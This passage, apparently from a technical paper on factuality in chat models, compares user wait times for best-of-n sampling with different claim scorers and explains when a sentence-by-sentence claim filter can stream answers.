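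Chat systems normally show an answer while the model is still writing it, and a trained model can still do this. Best-of-n can't show anything until the model has finished the candidates and the scorer has rated them. Generating the candidates in parallel takes about as long as writing a single answer, but scoring adds to the wait. If an answer takes 10 seconds to write, a user would wait about 110 seconds for the first word with VeriScore and about 25 seconds with VeriFastScore. With SAFE, run one step at a time, the wait would be close to half an hour, which might be acceptable for a report prepared overnight but not for a conversation.

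A claim filter can shorten the wait by checking and releasing each sentence while the model writes the next. This works with Mohri and Hashimoto's method, in which the developer sets the cut-off in advance, if the scorer can rate a claim without seeing the rest of the answer. Noh and colleagues' rule sorts all the answer's claims by probability, so the filter has to wait for the whole answer.
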